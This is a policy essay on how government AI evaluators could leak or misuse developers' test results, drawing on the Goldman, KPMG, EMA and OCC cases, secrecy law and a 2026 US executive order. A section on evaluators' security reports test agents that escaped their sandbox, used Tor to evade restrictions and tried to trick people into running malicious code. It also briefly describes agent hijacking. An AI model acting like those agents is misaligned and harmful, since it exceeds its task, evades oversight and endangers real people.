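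Jason Gross, an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave about 35 confidential documents to Bansal, a former colleague who had moved to Goldman Sachs, over about 20 meetings, according to New York State's financial regulator. The Fed found that Goldman had used the information in presentations to current and prospective clients (Protess, 2016). Protess also reports that Goldman's investigators found leaked documents on the desk of Joseph Jiampietro, an executive who helped oversee Bansal.

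Goldman discovered the leak within about three months of Bansal's arrival, told the regulators, and fired both men in October 2014. It paid New York State $50 million in 2015 and agreed to stay out of some advisory work there for three years. In 2016 it paid the Fed another $36.3 million, bringing the fines to about $2.5 million per document.

Bansal and Gross each pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft, and the Federal Reserve (2015) barred Bansal from banking for life. The Fed also sought to fine and bar Jiampietro. His lawyer told Fortune (2016) that Jiampietro had never requested confidential supervisory information from anyone or used it for anyone's benefit.

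AI evaluators face the same risk because they recruit from the companies they test, and their staff can go back. The AI Security Institute reported in early 2024 that it had hired leaders from Google DeepMind. A waiting period before an evaluator's employee may join a developer would help somewhat, because a ranking of unreleased models is soon out of date. But it wouldn't stop leaks through people who haven't changed jobs, as happened in the Goldman case, and employees who leave may ignore it, as Bansal ignored the restriction he was under.

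### The audit inspectors' lists at KPMG

The accounting firm KPMG obtained its regulator's secret list of audits to inspect, which is much closer to an AI evaluator's private test items. American companies with listed shares must have outside accountants audit their books, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of those audits. It keeps the sample secret until it notifies the firm. A firm that learns early which audits are in the sample can improve those and neglect the rest, much as a developer could train a model on leaked test questions.

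KPMG had a strong motive to obtain confidential inspection information from its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In the 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined (46%), up from 34% the year before. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order in which KPMG admitted the facts, describes what followed.

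On his last day at the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied his files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the subjects inspectors would focus on, and the criteria for choosing audits. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner, told him in his first days at KPMG to remember where his paycheck came from. Sweet soon gave his superiors the list. He also helped an outside consultant that KPMG had hired to predict future inspections, so the firm learned how inspectors chose audits as well as which ones they had chosen that year.

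The 2015 list came too late for KPMG to change much, because it had already locked the files on all but two of the audits. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry at missing a promotion, phoned a friend who had moved to KPMG and read her the next list, which named 13 clients. KPMG had issued its opinions on those companies' accounts, but it allowed 45 days to assemble the final files. Staff used that time to review and revise the papers for seven banks on the list. To hide the purpose, a partner told colleagues that the work was part of a routine programme covering 35 banks.

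KPMG's results improved sharply. Inspectors had often criticised how it checked banks' general reserves for bad loans, but in 2016 they made no such criticism and praised two of the revised audits as unusually good. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks' audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the auditing of loan-loss reserves in six. With only ten audits, and of different banks, the comparison can't measure the effect of the cheating precisely, but the difference is large enough to show that the leaked list made the first results worthless.

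In February 2017, Wada supplied a list of 47 audits, along with inspectors' areas of focus for some of them. Middendorf responded that the information was "too good not to use". This time the audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed much more. Sweet's warning made one partner suspicious, and her concerns reached the firm's management. KPMG reported the matter to the PCAOB almost two years after Sweet had copied the files.

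The KPMG and Goldman leaks became known because people at the firms that benefited reported them. A foreign intelligence service would not report a leak, and neither would a small company with no compliance staff. The PCAOB's replacement inspections suggest a better check. An AI evaluator can hold back a fresh set of equally difficult questions and give them to any model whose scores have risen suspiciously. A model that does much better on the old set has probably been trained on it.

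Sweet also sent an audit partner the PCAOB's comments on a competitor's audit of a Spanish bank, to help the partner pitch for another Spanish bank's business. An AI company with a rival's test results could similarly tell a hospital or a bank which of the rival's safeguards had failed in government testing, and the rival might never learn why it lost the contract.

KPMG paid $50 million, but the settlement also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams (Debevoise, *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data*, 2019). The SEC had earlier brought cases against six people. Its announcement, *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, alleges that Wada was looking for a job at KPMG when he leaked the lists.

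A developer can also obtain test items without bribing or hiring anyone. If an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, every question passes through computers the developer controls. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping or studying the questions, but the evaluator would have trouble checking compliance.

### The hack of the European Medicines Agency

In early December 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union. The agency was reviewing several COVID-19 vaccines, so it held confidential files from competing manufacturers. Pfizer and BioNTech confirmed that the hackers had accessed some of their documents, and Moderna confirmed that they had accessed documents it exchanged with the agency before its formal submission, according to NetSec.News' *Hackers Behind European Medicines Agency Cyberattack Publish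 Stolen COVID-19 Vaccine Data*.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) said its attackers took a limited number of documents. Oakes (2021), in *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack*, reports that the intrusion affected only one IT application. It still exposed documents on two rival vaccines. An AI evaluator that keeps five companies' transcripts in one system could leak all of them through a similarly small breach, even if the rest of its network stayed secure.

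The agency announced the breach within days of the attack, though it is less clear how long the hackers had been inside its systems. Stolen documents were on hacking forums by 31 December. No penalty for the attackers is publicly known. According to SecurityWeek, Pfizer and BioNTech said no trial participants appeared to have been identified from the data.

EMA found that the hackers had altered some of the stolen internal emails about the vaccine reviews before releasing them, in ways that could undermine trust in the vaccines. A thief could do the same to an AI evaluator by publishing real test results with one company's scores changed. To correct the record, the evaluator would then have to release confidential results or ask the public to trust its account.

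The agency kept working, and the EU authorised two vaccines around the turn of the year. The manufacturers had to keep sending documents after the breach because they needed approval to sell in Europe. An AI developer, however, can withhold its next model from AISI or its American counterpart and still release it.

### The emails of an American bank regulator

An email breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest American banks alongside the Fed, exposed examination material. The OCC noticed unusual activity on 11 February 2025 and announced an incident on 26 February. PYMNTS's *OCC Notifies Congress of ‘Major Security Incident’ Involving Email Access* reports that the OCC later classed the breach as a major incident. The agency told Congress this on 8 April, eight weeks after it noticed the activity.

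The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that the intruder had used a service account, which is an account that belongs to software rather than a person. This one had administrator privileges, so it could open many employees' mailboxes. TechRadar's *US regulator OCC notifies Congress of major security breach* puts the scale at more than 150,000 emails from about 100 bank regulators, though its sources are anonymous.

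BeyondMachines, citing Bloomberg, reports that the emails went back to June 2023. The intruder may have broken in later, since mailboxes hold old messages, but if the break-in happened that month, it went unnoticed for about 20 months.

The exposed emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that examiners used in supervision. Rodney Hood, then the OCC's acting head, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" (OCC, 2025). The agency planned to tell individual banks whether their data had been exposed, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC publishes letter with details about agency data breach* (2025). No penalty for the intruder is publicly known.

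Keeping examination reports in a locked archive would not have protected the findings if examiners had also discussed them by email. Likewise, an AI evaluator who emails a colleague that a jailbreak worked on one model but not another has copied part of the comparison into a less secure system, and a rule that deletes transcripts after six months won't delete the email.

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly responded by sharing much less information with the OCC electronically. The OCC has legal authority over both banks, so they could not withdraw altogether, whereas an AI developer could do so after a leak.

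### What the law forbids

In the United States, it is illegal to use or disclose confidential bank supervisory information without the regulator's approval, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Fined $36M for Using Secret Fed Data to Score Deals* (2016). This information includes bank examinations and other confidential reports by regulators. The rules bind the recipient as well as the leaker, which allowed the Fed to fine Goldman, but they don't cover tests of AI models.

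The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose companies' trade secrets and certain other confidential business information learned on the job, unless a law authorises the disclosure. It therefore covers the American evaluator's staff and the officials from other agencies who join its tests. Offenders must lose their jobs and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

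The Act has gaps, however. It applies to someone who is an officer or employee, so it doesn't clearly cover a person who resigns before disclosing anything. It names a few kinds of outsider, including private-sector staff formally assigned to an agency, which suggests that it leaves out ordinary contractors. The Supreme Court also held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that an injured company cannot sue under the Act, although the company can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information.

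Information can also get out lawfully. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency may refuse if they fall within one of nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. Exemption 8 covers reports on examinations of financial institutions, and Congress has written no equivalent for AI evaluators. These exemptions allow an agency to refuse but do not require it to, so a duty of secrecy has to come from another law.

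In the European Union, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Under the article, authorities may request only data strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete data once they no longer need it. Article 78 sets no penalty for a leak. The EU's founding treaties bind its officials to professional secrecy even after they leave, so EU law covers a former official who goes to work for a developer more clearly than the American Trade Secrets Act does.

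Britain relies mainly on general law. A court can stop or punish the misuse of information that someone received in confidence, and regulations from 2018 add protection for trade secrets. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some damaging disclosures by government employees a crime, such as those that harm defence or lead to an offence. Disclosing a working jailbreak might be a crime under the Act if criminals used it, but disclosing a ranking of companies probably would not be.

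British financial regulators have a much clearer rule. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for them to disclose confidential information they received about a firm, whether or not the firm had to supply it. Parliament could give AISI's staff the same duty without giving AISI power to compel access. This reform would be modest, and developers would have little reason to oppose it.

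### The Blaszczak ruling

American prosecutors used to be able to punish leaks more severely by charging them as fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A court made such charges harder to bring in a case about Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. David Blaszczak, a consultant who had once worked at the agency that runs Medicare, obtained its unannounced plans to change payments for certain treatments. He passed them to a hedge fund, whose staff traded shares of the companies affected.

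Fraud law protects property, so the prosecutors argued that the agency's confidential plans were its property. A jury convicted the defendants of several offences in 2018, and a federal appeals court in New York upheld the verdicts the following year. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in another case, *Kelly v. United States*, that the power to regulate is not property under fraud law. It then sent the Blaszczak case back to the appeals court, which ruled two to one in December 2022 that the plans were neither property under the fraud laws nor a "thing of value" under the law against stealing from the government.

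A developer's classifier design remains the developer's property even when the government holds a copy, and anyone who stole it could be charged with trade secret theft. But the cross-developer comparison is the government's own work and belongs to none of the companies. If courts treated the comparison like the Medicare plans, it would have the weakest protection under fraud law of anything in the record, even though it is the part that only an evaluator can produce.

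The ruling may not extend to test results. A court could treat a test result, which is a finding about somebody's product, differently from a payment plan, which is a step towards a regulation. The decision also binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. NIST, the American evaluator's parent agency, has its headquarters in Maryland, and most of the leading developers are in California. The STOCK Act of 2012 separately bars federal employees from using confidential information from their work for private profit.

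Both insider cases look less secure since Blaszczak. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty in New York to stealing the government's confidential information, and such a case would probably be harder to bring there now. Prosecutors charged the KPMG leak as wire fraud, on the theory that the inspection lists were the PCAOB's property, and a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada in 2019. BTW Media warns against presenting the verdicts in that case as current convictions. The fines on Goldman and KPMG rested on regulatory rules that did not depend on whether the information counted as property.

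### Material that developers hand over voluntarily

Most of these laws give similar protection to material a developer volunteers and material it must supply. Protection for what the evaluator finds out by itself is less consistent.

| Law | Material a developer volunteers | The evaluator's own findings |
|---|---|---|
| US bank secrecy rules | Not covered | Not covered |
| US Trade Secrets Act | Covered | Probably covered where they reveal a company's secrets |
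| US freedom-of-information Exemption 4 | Covered if the company keeps it private | Doubtful |
| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Covered if the AI Office obtained it in its work under the Act | Probably covered |
| UK law of confidence | Covered if the company supplied it in confidence | Uncertain unless a contract covers them |
| UK freedom-of-information exemptions | Covered if disclosure would be a breach of confidence | Covered only if commercial harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure, or another exemption applies |

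In the United States, it is unclear whether Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers an evaluator's scores, because the exemption applies to information "obtained from a person." In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to let the Federal Reserve use it to withhold details of its emergency loans, because the Fed had created that information itself. A developer supplies the model, but the evaluator's staff produce the score. A court might protect the score because it reveals confidential facts about the model, or it might treat the score as information the government created, which the exemption doesn't cover.

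The British exemption for information received in confidence has a similar limit, since it covers only what a public body obtained from somebody else. To withhold its own findings, AISI would have to rely on other exemptions, such as those for commercial interests and national security. Both generally require it to weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. The argument for disclosure could be strong if AISI had found that a popular product was unsafe.

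Contracts can fill some of the gaps. Under a US cooperative research and development agreement, a contract between a federal laboratory and a company, the laboratory may protect its own results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. Whether this helps the American evaluator depends on the terms of its agreements with developers. The government can also classify results that bear on national security, which makes the penalties for leaking them much heavier. But this would make it harder to warn other companies whose models share a weakness, since their engineers may not have security clearances.

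For now, a developer's best protection against a careless evaluator is the threat to stop cooperating. Developers would lose that protection if testing became mandatory. The Trump administration was considering mandatory reviews of all new models when CAISI announced its new voluntary testing agreements in May 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A company that couldn't withdraw would have to depend on the law, so a government that makes testing compulsory should close these gaps in the same bill.

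### The evaluators' own security

As of early December 2026, no leak of a developer's secrets from a government AI evaluator is publicly known. The most serious security failure disclosed by such an evaluator is AISI's July 2026 incident, in which AI agents acted outside their task and targeted real people and organisations. The incident is the best public evidence of how well an evaluator monitors its own systems, though it was not a theft of developers' files.

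The agents' unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July, according to a technical report by the AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted in Willison (2026). On 28 July AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened. That was fast compared with the OCC, which took a day to start its formal response. But the agents had already been active for up to three days, and AISI caught them only through general network monitoring, because nobody was watching the tests as they ran.

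*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that one agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also sent files to people through an online transfer service to persuade them to run malicious code. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI ended the tests, quarantined the affected systems and cut off access to the models. An agent that could reach confidential files might use Tor or a transfer service to send them out.

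In an earlier experiment, reported in April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep software from reaching anything outside. Despite the countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. None of this was a developer's secret, and AISI was looking for such leaks. But a timeline of research could reveal which company's model was being tested and when.

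AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports three changes made with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Testers must now justify internet access, and monitors watch the riskiest tests as they happen. AISI has also reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. It has resumed most testing and describes these changes as a first phase.

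The changes should make it harder for an agent to send out secrets, since they restrict its routes to the internet and give staff a chance to stop it. They would do little to prevent leaks like those at the New York Fed and the PCAOB, where employees passed on documents they were allowed to read, or to stop an intruder with an administrator's account, as at the OCC. AISI may well have other defences against these. In July it described using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations, which are closer to the weaknesses that hackers exploit.

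The lack of a known leak is only weak reassurance. AISI and its American counterpart have each existed for about three years, or six evaluator-years in total. If each had a 2% yearly risk of a serious leak, the chance of a clean record so far would be 0.98⁶, or 89%. At a 10% yearly risk the chance would be 53%, and it would fall to 5% only if the yearly risk reached 39%. These figures also assume that an evaluator would notice and disclose every leak, but the PCAOB went almost two years without noticing that KPMG had its lists.

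## How a government could misuse what it knows

The leaks at the New York Fed and the PCAOB happened because employees broke rules, but an official who misuses an evaluator's record may be authorized to read it. Secrecy laws generally forbid officials from giving a ranking of companies to a rival or a newspaper, but they do much less to stop officials from using the ranking to decide which company gets a government contract.

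### What an official could do with the comparison

One way to favour a company is to write the requirements for a contract so that only its product meets them. This takes knowledge of how its rivals score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) sets the results of three American models beside those of a Chinese one. Four of its nine tests are enough to show how the trick would work:

| Test | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
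|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning browser flaws into attacks) | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 92.9% | 90.9% | 95.5% |

An agency that required at least 50% on ExploitBench would rule out every model in the table except Mythos Preview. If it required 68% on CTF-Archive Diamond, only GPT-5.5 would qualify, although the difference between the top two scores on that test could be due to chance. Either requirement would look like a neutral technical standard. An official who had only OpenAI's results would not know which requirements would exclude its rivals' models.

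Officials can also hand out early access to unreleased models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical White House that secretly gives the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. One company's results would show officials that its model was good, but they would need every company's results to know whether the Democrats could buy something as good elsewhere.

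AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so officials who want to press a company that is out of favour can probably find something true and damaging in its own results. Comparing those results with its rivals' helps officials choose the test on which the company does worst against them. The comparison also shows whether the government could replace the company's model with another, which affects how hard officials can push. If two rivals have the same fault, officials can leave that out, because the company has no way to prove it.

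The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that vetting before release gives any administration this sort of leverage, because the government is then the only obstacle between a developer and its revenue. It thinks concessions that serve the public at first could become a tool for restricting speech. A company in this position would badly want to see the comparison, because it might show that officials had singled the company out.

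Officials need the whole comparison to publish selectively, because they can't know which results to leave out until they have seen them all. Among the American models, Mythos Preview came first on five of CAISI's nine tests and GPT-5.5 on the other four, often by tiny margins. CAISI published all nine results, but an official could have made either model look like the clear leader by publishing only the tests it won, and every figure would still have been accurate. Officials can also mislead through timing, since a weakness that three companies share will mostly hurt the one the government names first.

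Other government agencies could use the test results for their own aims. Safety testers look for weaknesses so that developers can fix them, but an intelligence service may prefer to leave them unfixed. CAISI tests models for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and an AI agent reads and follows them. A spy agency with one company's results would know how to hijack that company's agents. With every company's results, it could pick an attack that works on most companies' agents and use it on a foreign ministry without knowing whose agent the ministry had bought. Trade officials could also use the results, for instance to decide whose models to put under export controls.

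The American evaluator already works closely with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. NIST says the evaluator's mission includes coordinating with them on how to test models and on the assessments themselves. These agencies have good reason to take part, because they know far more about real attackers than a measurement agency does. But the companies handed over their models for safety testing and can't see where the results go next.

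### Washington in 2026: what is documented

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

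*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that an intelligence agency makes the final decision on coverage, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Developers can decline to join the framework, but Breaking Defense (2026) found no way for them to opt out of the NSA's assessments. They may not learn the results, because the order requires agencies to share them only "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service reads the order as directing agencies to assess how models might be used in both defensive and offensive cyber operations. This may only mean studying what attackers could do, but the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems itself.

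Several later events bear on whether the government might misuse what it learns. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Event | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's reports, June | A senator's letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish | Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports |
| Access to new models, June and July | OpenAI's statement that it limited a launch at the government's request | The government now decides who gets restricted models from OpenAI and Anthropic |
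| Testing framework, August | The lawsuit over it and 132 heavily redacted pages | The White House does not intend to publish it |
| CAISSI's reporting line, autumn | The head of NIST doubles as acting director | Staff received a request to report informally to a White House office |

The Wall Street Journal broke the first story on 9 June. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the executive order into effect. CAISI was to continue testing internally. Cairncross's White House office also reportedly asked companies in September to keep new models from AISI. The instruction to CAISI has never become public, and the executive order does not mention CAISI's reports.

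When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it said publicly that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. According to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC, the administration now dictates who may use restricted models from both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House calls participation voluntary.

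The best-documented case of secrecy concerns the framework, which the White House says it finalised on 1 August. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies, then sued four government bodies on 1 September. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), the executive order classified only the method for measuring models, and the government has already disclosed the framework to private companies. If so, officials are withholding the framework from the public after showing it to the companies under review.

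The lawsuit has produced little. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government had redacted nearly everything in the first 132 pages it released, apart from details such as the names of two technology officials. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the national cyber director's office still refused in a letter to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

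The claim about CAISSI's staff comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press because they feared reprisals against current staff. ABC News carried the story on 8 November. The officials described an informal arrangement, so there may be no document that could confirm it. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

### How the June pause fits the July report

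On 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI published a 21-page report on a Chinese model, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026). It had finished the work on 8 July. On 23 July CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Either the pause had exceptions, officials had lifted it, or the Journal's sources had overstated it.

An exception for Chinese models is the most likely explanation. Both July assessments were of Chinese models, and by November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August, so a pause meant to last only until agencies had carried out the order should have ended about then. Instead, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

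The exception allowed the release of a good deal of information about American companies. The GLM-5.2 report names Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and gives their scores with system-level safeguards, such as the developers' classifiers, switched off. No outsider could have produced those figures. The Kimi K3 assessment, six days later, gave only an average of the American models' scores, and nobody has publicly explained the difference.

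The GLM-5.2 report also compares safeguards. It found that the Chinese model answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But it draws conclusions only about GLM-5.2, not about which American company's safeguards are stronger.

This pattern could reflect either selective publication in favour of American industry, which CAISI's mission includes defending abroad, or a sensible security policy. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards, so a report on its weaknesses gives attackers little, whereas a report on a private model's weaknesses could help them a lot. The two July reports aren't enough to establish which motive was at work. A report that criticised one American company by name, or a written policy on what CAISI may publish, would be better evidence.

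### The administration's reasons

The reported reason for the pause was growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. An attacker might learn from a detailed public assessment which model to use and for what. Senator Ted Budd accepted much of this but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". In a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he agreed with the effort to secure critical systems and called the NSA's expertise essential. But he thought open findings helped AI research as a whole, and he singled out CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models for praise.

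Security is a good reason to withhold the details of a working attack. It is a weaker reason to withhold a finding that a company's safeguards failed, and a still weaker reason to withhold the framework's rules about who gets a model first.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* lists the classified benchmark as one of the order's gaps. Classifying the benchmark keeps developers from training on it, but a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't rerun a test it isn't allowed to see. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable, arguing that a government benchmark able to measure when a model has become dangerous is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order was.

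The White House told the Journal that its AI policy is "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contribute. Some people quoted by ABC News think that bringing the evaluator closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money, and it would benefit from both. A small office that nobody senior listens to can't do much about a dangerous model, whereas the White House can get a developer's chief executive on the phone within the hour.

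There is no sign of the money so far. AISI's example also suggests that an evaluator can be well funded without answering to the head of government's own staff, since AISI built up a far larger budget than CAISSI's inside an ordinary ministry. Closeness to the president gets findings to him quickly, but it would also let his staff ask for a finding about a particular company or ask the evaluator to suppress one. Critics worry that the administration could mute or alter CAISSI's results to please the industry, though ABC News reports no instance of either.

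### No known use against a company

As of early December 2026, no public source shows a government using findings from across developers against any one of them, or officials using such findings to steer a contract or help a favoured company.

The American government has acted against individual companies. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended two models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. No public evidence ties the directive to a comparison with other companies' models. The Center for American Progress, a sharp critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

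A separate dispute is better evidence of hostility. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. The dispute was about contract terms, and officials needed no test results to start it, which suggests that a government determined to punish a company can do so without an evaluator.

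The comparison matters more to officials who want to look fair than to those willing to target a company openly. It could help them write a seemingly neutral standard that excludes one company. Such a standard is much harder to challenge in court than an open quarrel, and much harder for a journalist to notice.

This also makes the lack of evidence less reassuring, since a developer that suspected foul play could not check its rivals' results and might not dare to complain. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation on the right (in *What Should Be Done*, 2026) and the Center for American Progress on the left, describe the voluntary programme as licensing in practice. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Nobody can show that officials applied a rule selectively if there is no rule.

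### Limits on purpose

The most direct remedy is a rule that officials may use what they learn from safety testing only for safety. Executive Order 14409 goes partway by making the government's access to covered models subject to "appropriate" requirements on use and nondisclosure, among other protections. But the details are presumably in the unpublished framework, and the order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. A company could enforce such a limit only if a contract or a statute contained it.

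Limiting CAISI to using its record of test results for its own mission would rule out little, because the mission is so broad that almost any use would serve some part of it. National security alone could cover a spy agency's interest in a jailbreak that the developer hasn't fixed.

A law that lists permitted and forbidden uses would work better than one that relies on a general phrase. It could allow evaluators to use results to warn developers, to alert the operators of hospitals or power grids, and to tell ministers that a model has crossed a written danger threshold. It could forbid the use of results in purchasing, trade negotiations and offensive operations. Each prohibition has a drawback. For example, a defence ministry choosing a model for its own networks ought to know if the model's safeguards are poor, and under a strict ban it would have to run its own test to find out. That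 seems acceptable, because bidders would know about the ministry's test and could challenge the result.

Legal protections can also expire. Gold Eagle, the administration's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, depends on a 2015 law that shields companies when they share cyber information with the government. According to Protect Democracy's memorandum, those protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them, and an administration official had admitted the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. A limit on how officials may use test results should last at least as long as the government keeps the results.

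### A wall between testers and enforcers

A government can also keep the comparison from anyone who awards contracts or imposes penalties. Testers would hold the combined results, and enforcement officials would get only what they needed to act on a particular danger.

AISI has no enforcement powers, so its evaluation work is roughly separate from enforcement by default. In the EU, the Commission, which includes the AI Office, both receives the companies' documents and can fine them. In the United States, the evaluator and the bureau that issued the June directive both belong to the Commerce Department. Even if their staffs were barred from sharing information, the commerce secretary could ask either of them for a briefing. If CAISI's staff also report to the White House, that creates a second way around the restriction, above the secretary's level.

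Barring testers from telling enforcers anything would defeat the point of testing, because somebody has to act when a model is dangerous. The testers could instead send enforcers a notice whenever a model crosses a published threshold, with the same form and deadline for every company. If three of five models crossed it, the enforcers would receive three notices, and if they acted on only one, they would have to explain why in writing. They would not see the full ranking or the results for the two models below the threshold.

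This arrangement works only if the thresholds are set honestly. Officials who knew the scores in advance could set a threshold just above the score of a model from a developer they favor and just below that of one from a developer they dislike, as in the contract example. Someone therefore has to set the threshold before the tests begin, ideally someone who has not seen the previous round's results. But few people who haven't seen those results understand the tests well enough to set a sensible threshold.

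### Fixed terms for directors

Directors who can lose their jobs overnight will find it hard to refuse a minister's request. The American center lost two directors in 2026. The government fired the first within days, and *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the second, Chris Fall, had resigned by July. No public evidence shows that either man left because he had resisted pressure over a company's results.

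A five-year term would outlast any one presidential term and make a dismissal conspicuous, but it would not stop a director from resigning, as Fall did. It would also offer little protection unless the law allowed dismissal only for serious misconduct or failure, and American courts are wary of such limits. In 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down such limits for the single heads of two agencies. CAISI's director is much more junior, so a court might treat the post differently.

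An administration that could not fire the director could still cut the office's budget, and the office has little it could cut before it had to stop testing. A fixed term would also protect a bad director. If a president appointed a loyalist in the last month in office, the next administration would have to keep that person for years.

### Logs of who consulted what

A log of who opened the comparison, when, and why would help investigators after a suspected misuse. If a procurement official read the rankings a few days before a company's bid failed, an investigator would know whom to question. The log might also deter officials who don't want to have to explain why they looked.

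The log records who reads the file, but misuse usually happens afterwards. An official with a legitimate reason to open the file can remember a ranking of five companies without taking a note. Informal briefings are a bigger gap. If CAISSI's staff brief a White House office in conversation, nobody there needs to open the file, and the log will show only that CAISSI's employees looked at their own work. To close this gap, staff would have to record every briefing they give outside the evaluator, including phone calls, but the people most likely to press for an improper briefing are also the most likely to ask for it off the record.

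The log also needs a reviewer who doesn't work for the officials named in it. The log would itself be sensitive, since a sudden rise in access to one developer's file could reveal that a launch or an investigation was near.

### Reports to the legislature

Executive Order 14409 doesn't require any report to Congress. Legislators have relied on letters, such as Budd's, and on the administration's willingness to answer them. A statute could require the evaluator to tell a committee, in confidence, how many models it had tested, which agencies had asked for results, and whether officials had blocked or changed a publication.

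The executive branch writes such reports, so officials who withhold results selectively can also report selectively, and the majority party may not want to embarrass its own president. The Center for American Progress would go further and require public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override whenever the government restricts a model. Of these, court review would probably help a company under pressure most, because a judge could order the government to show how it had treated rivals with similar results. But if those results were classified, even the company's own lawyers might have trouble seeing them.

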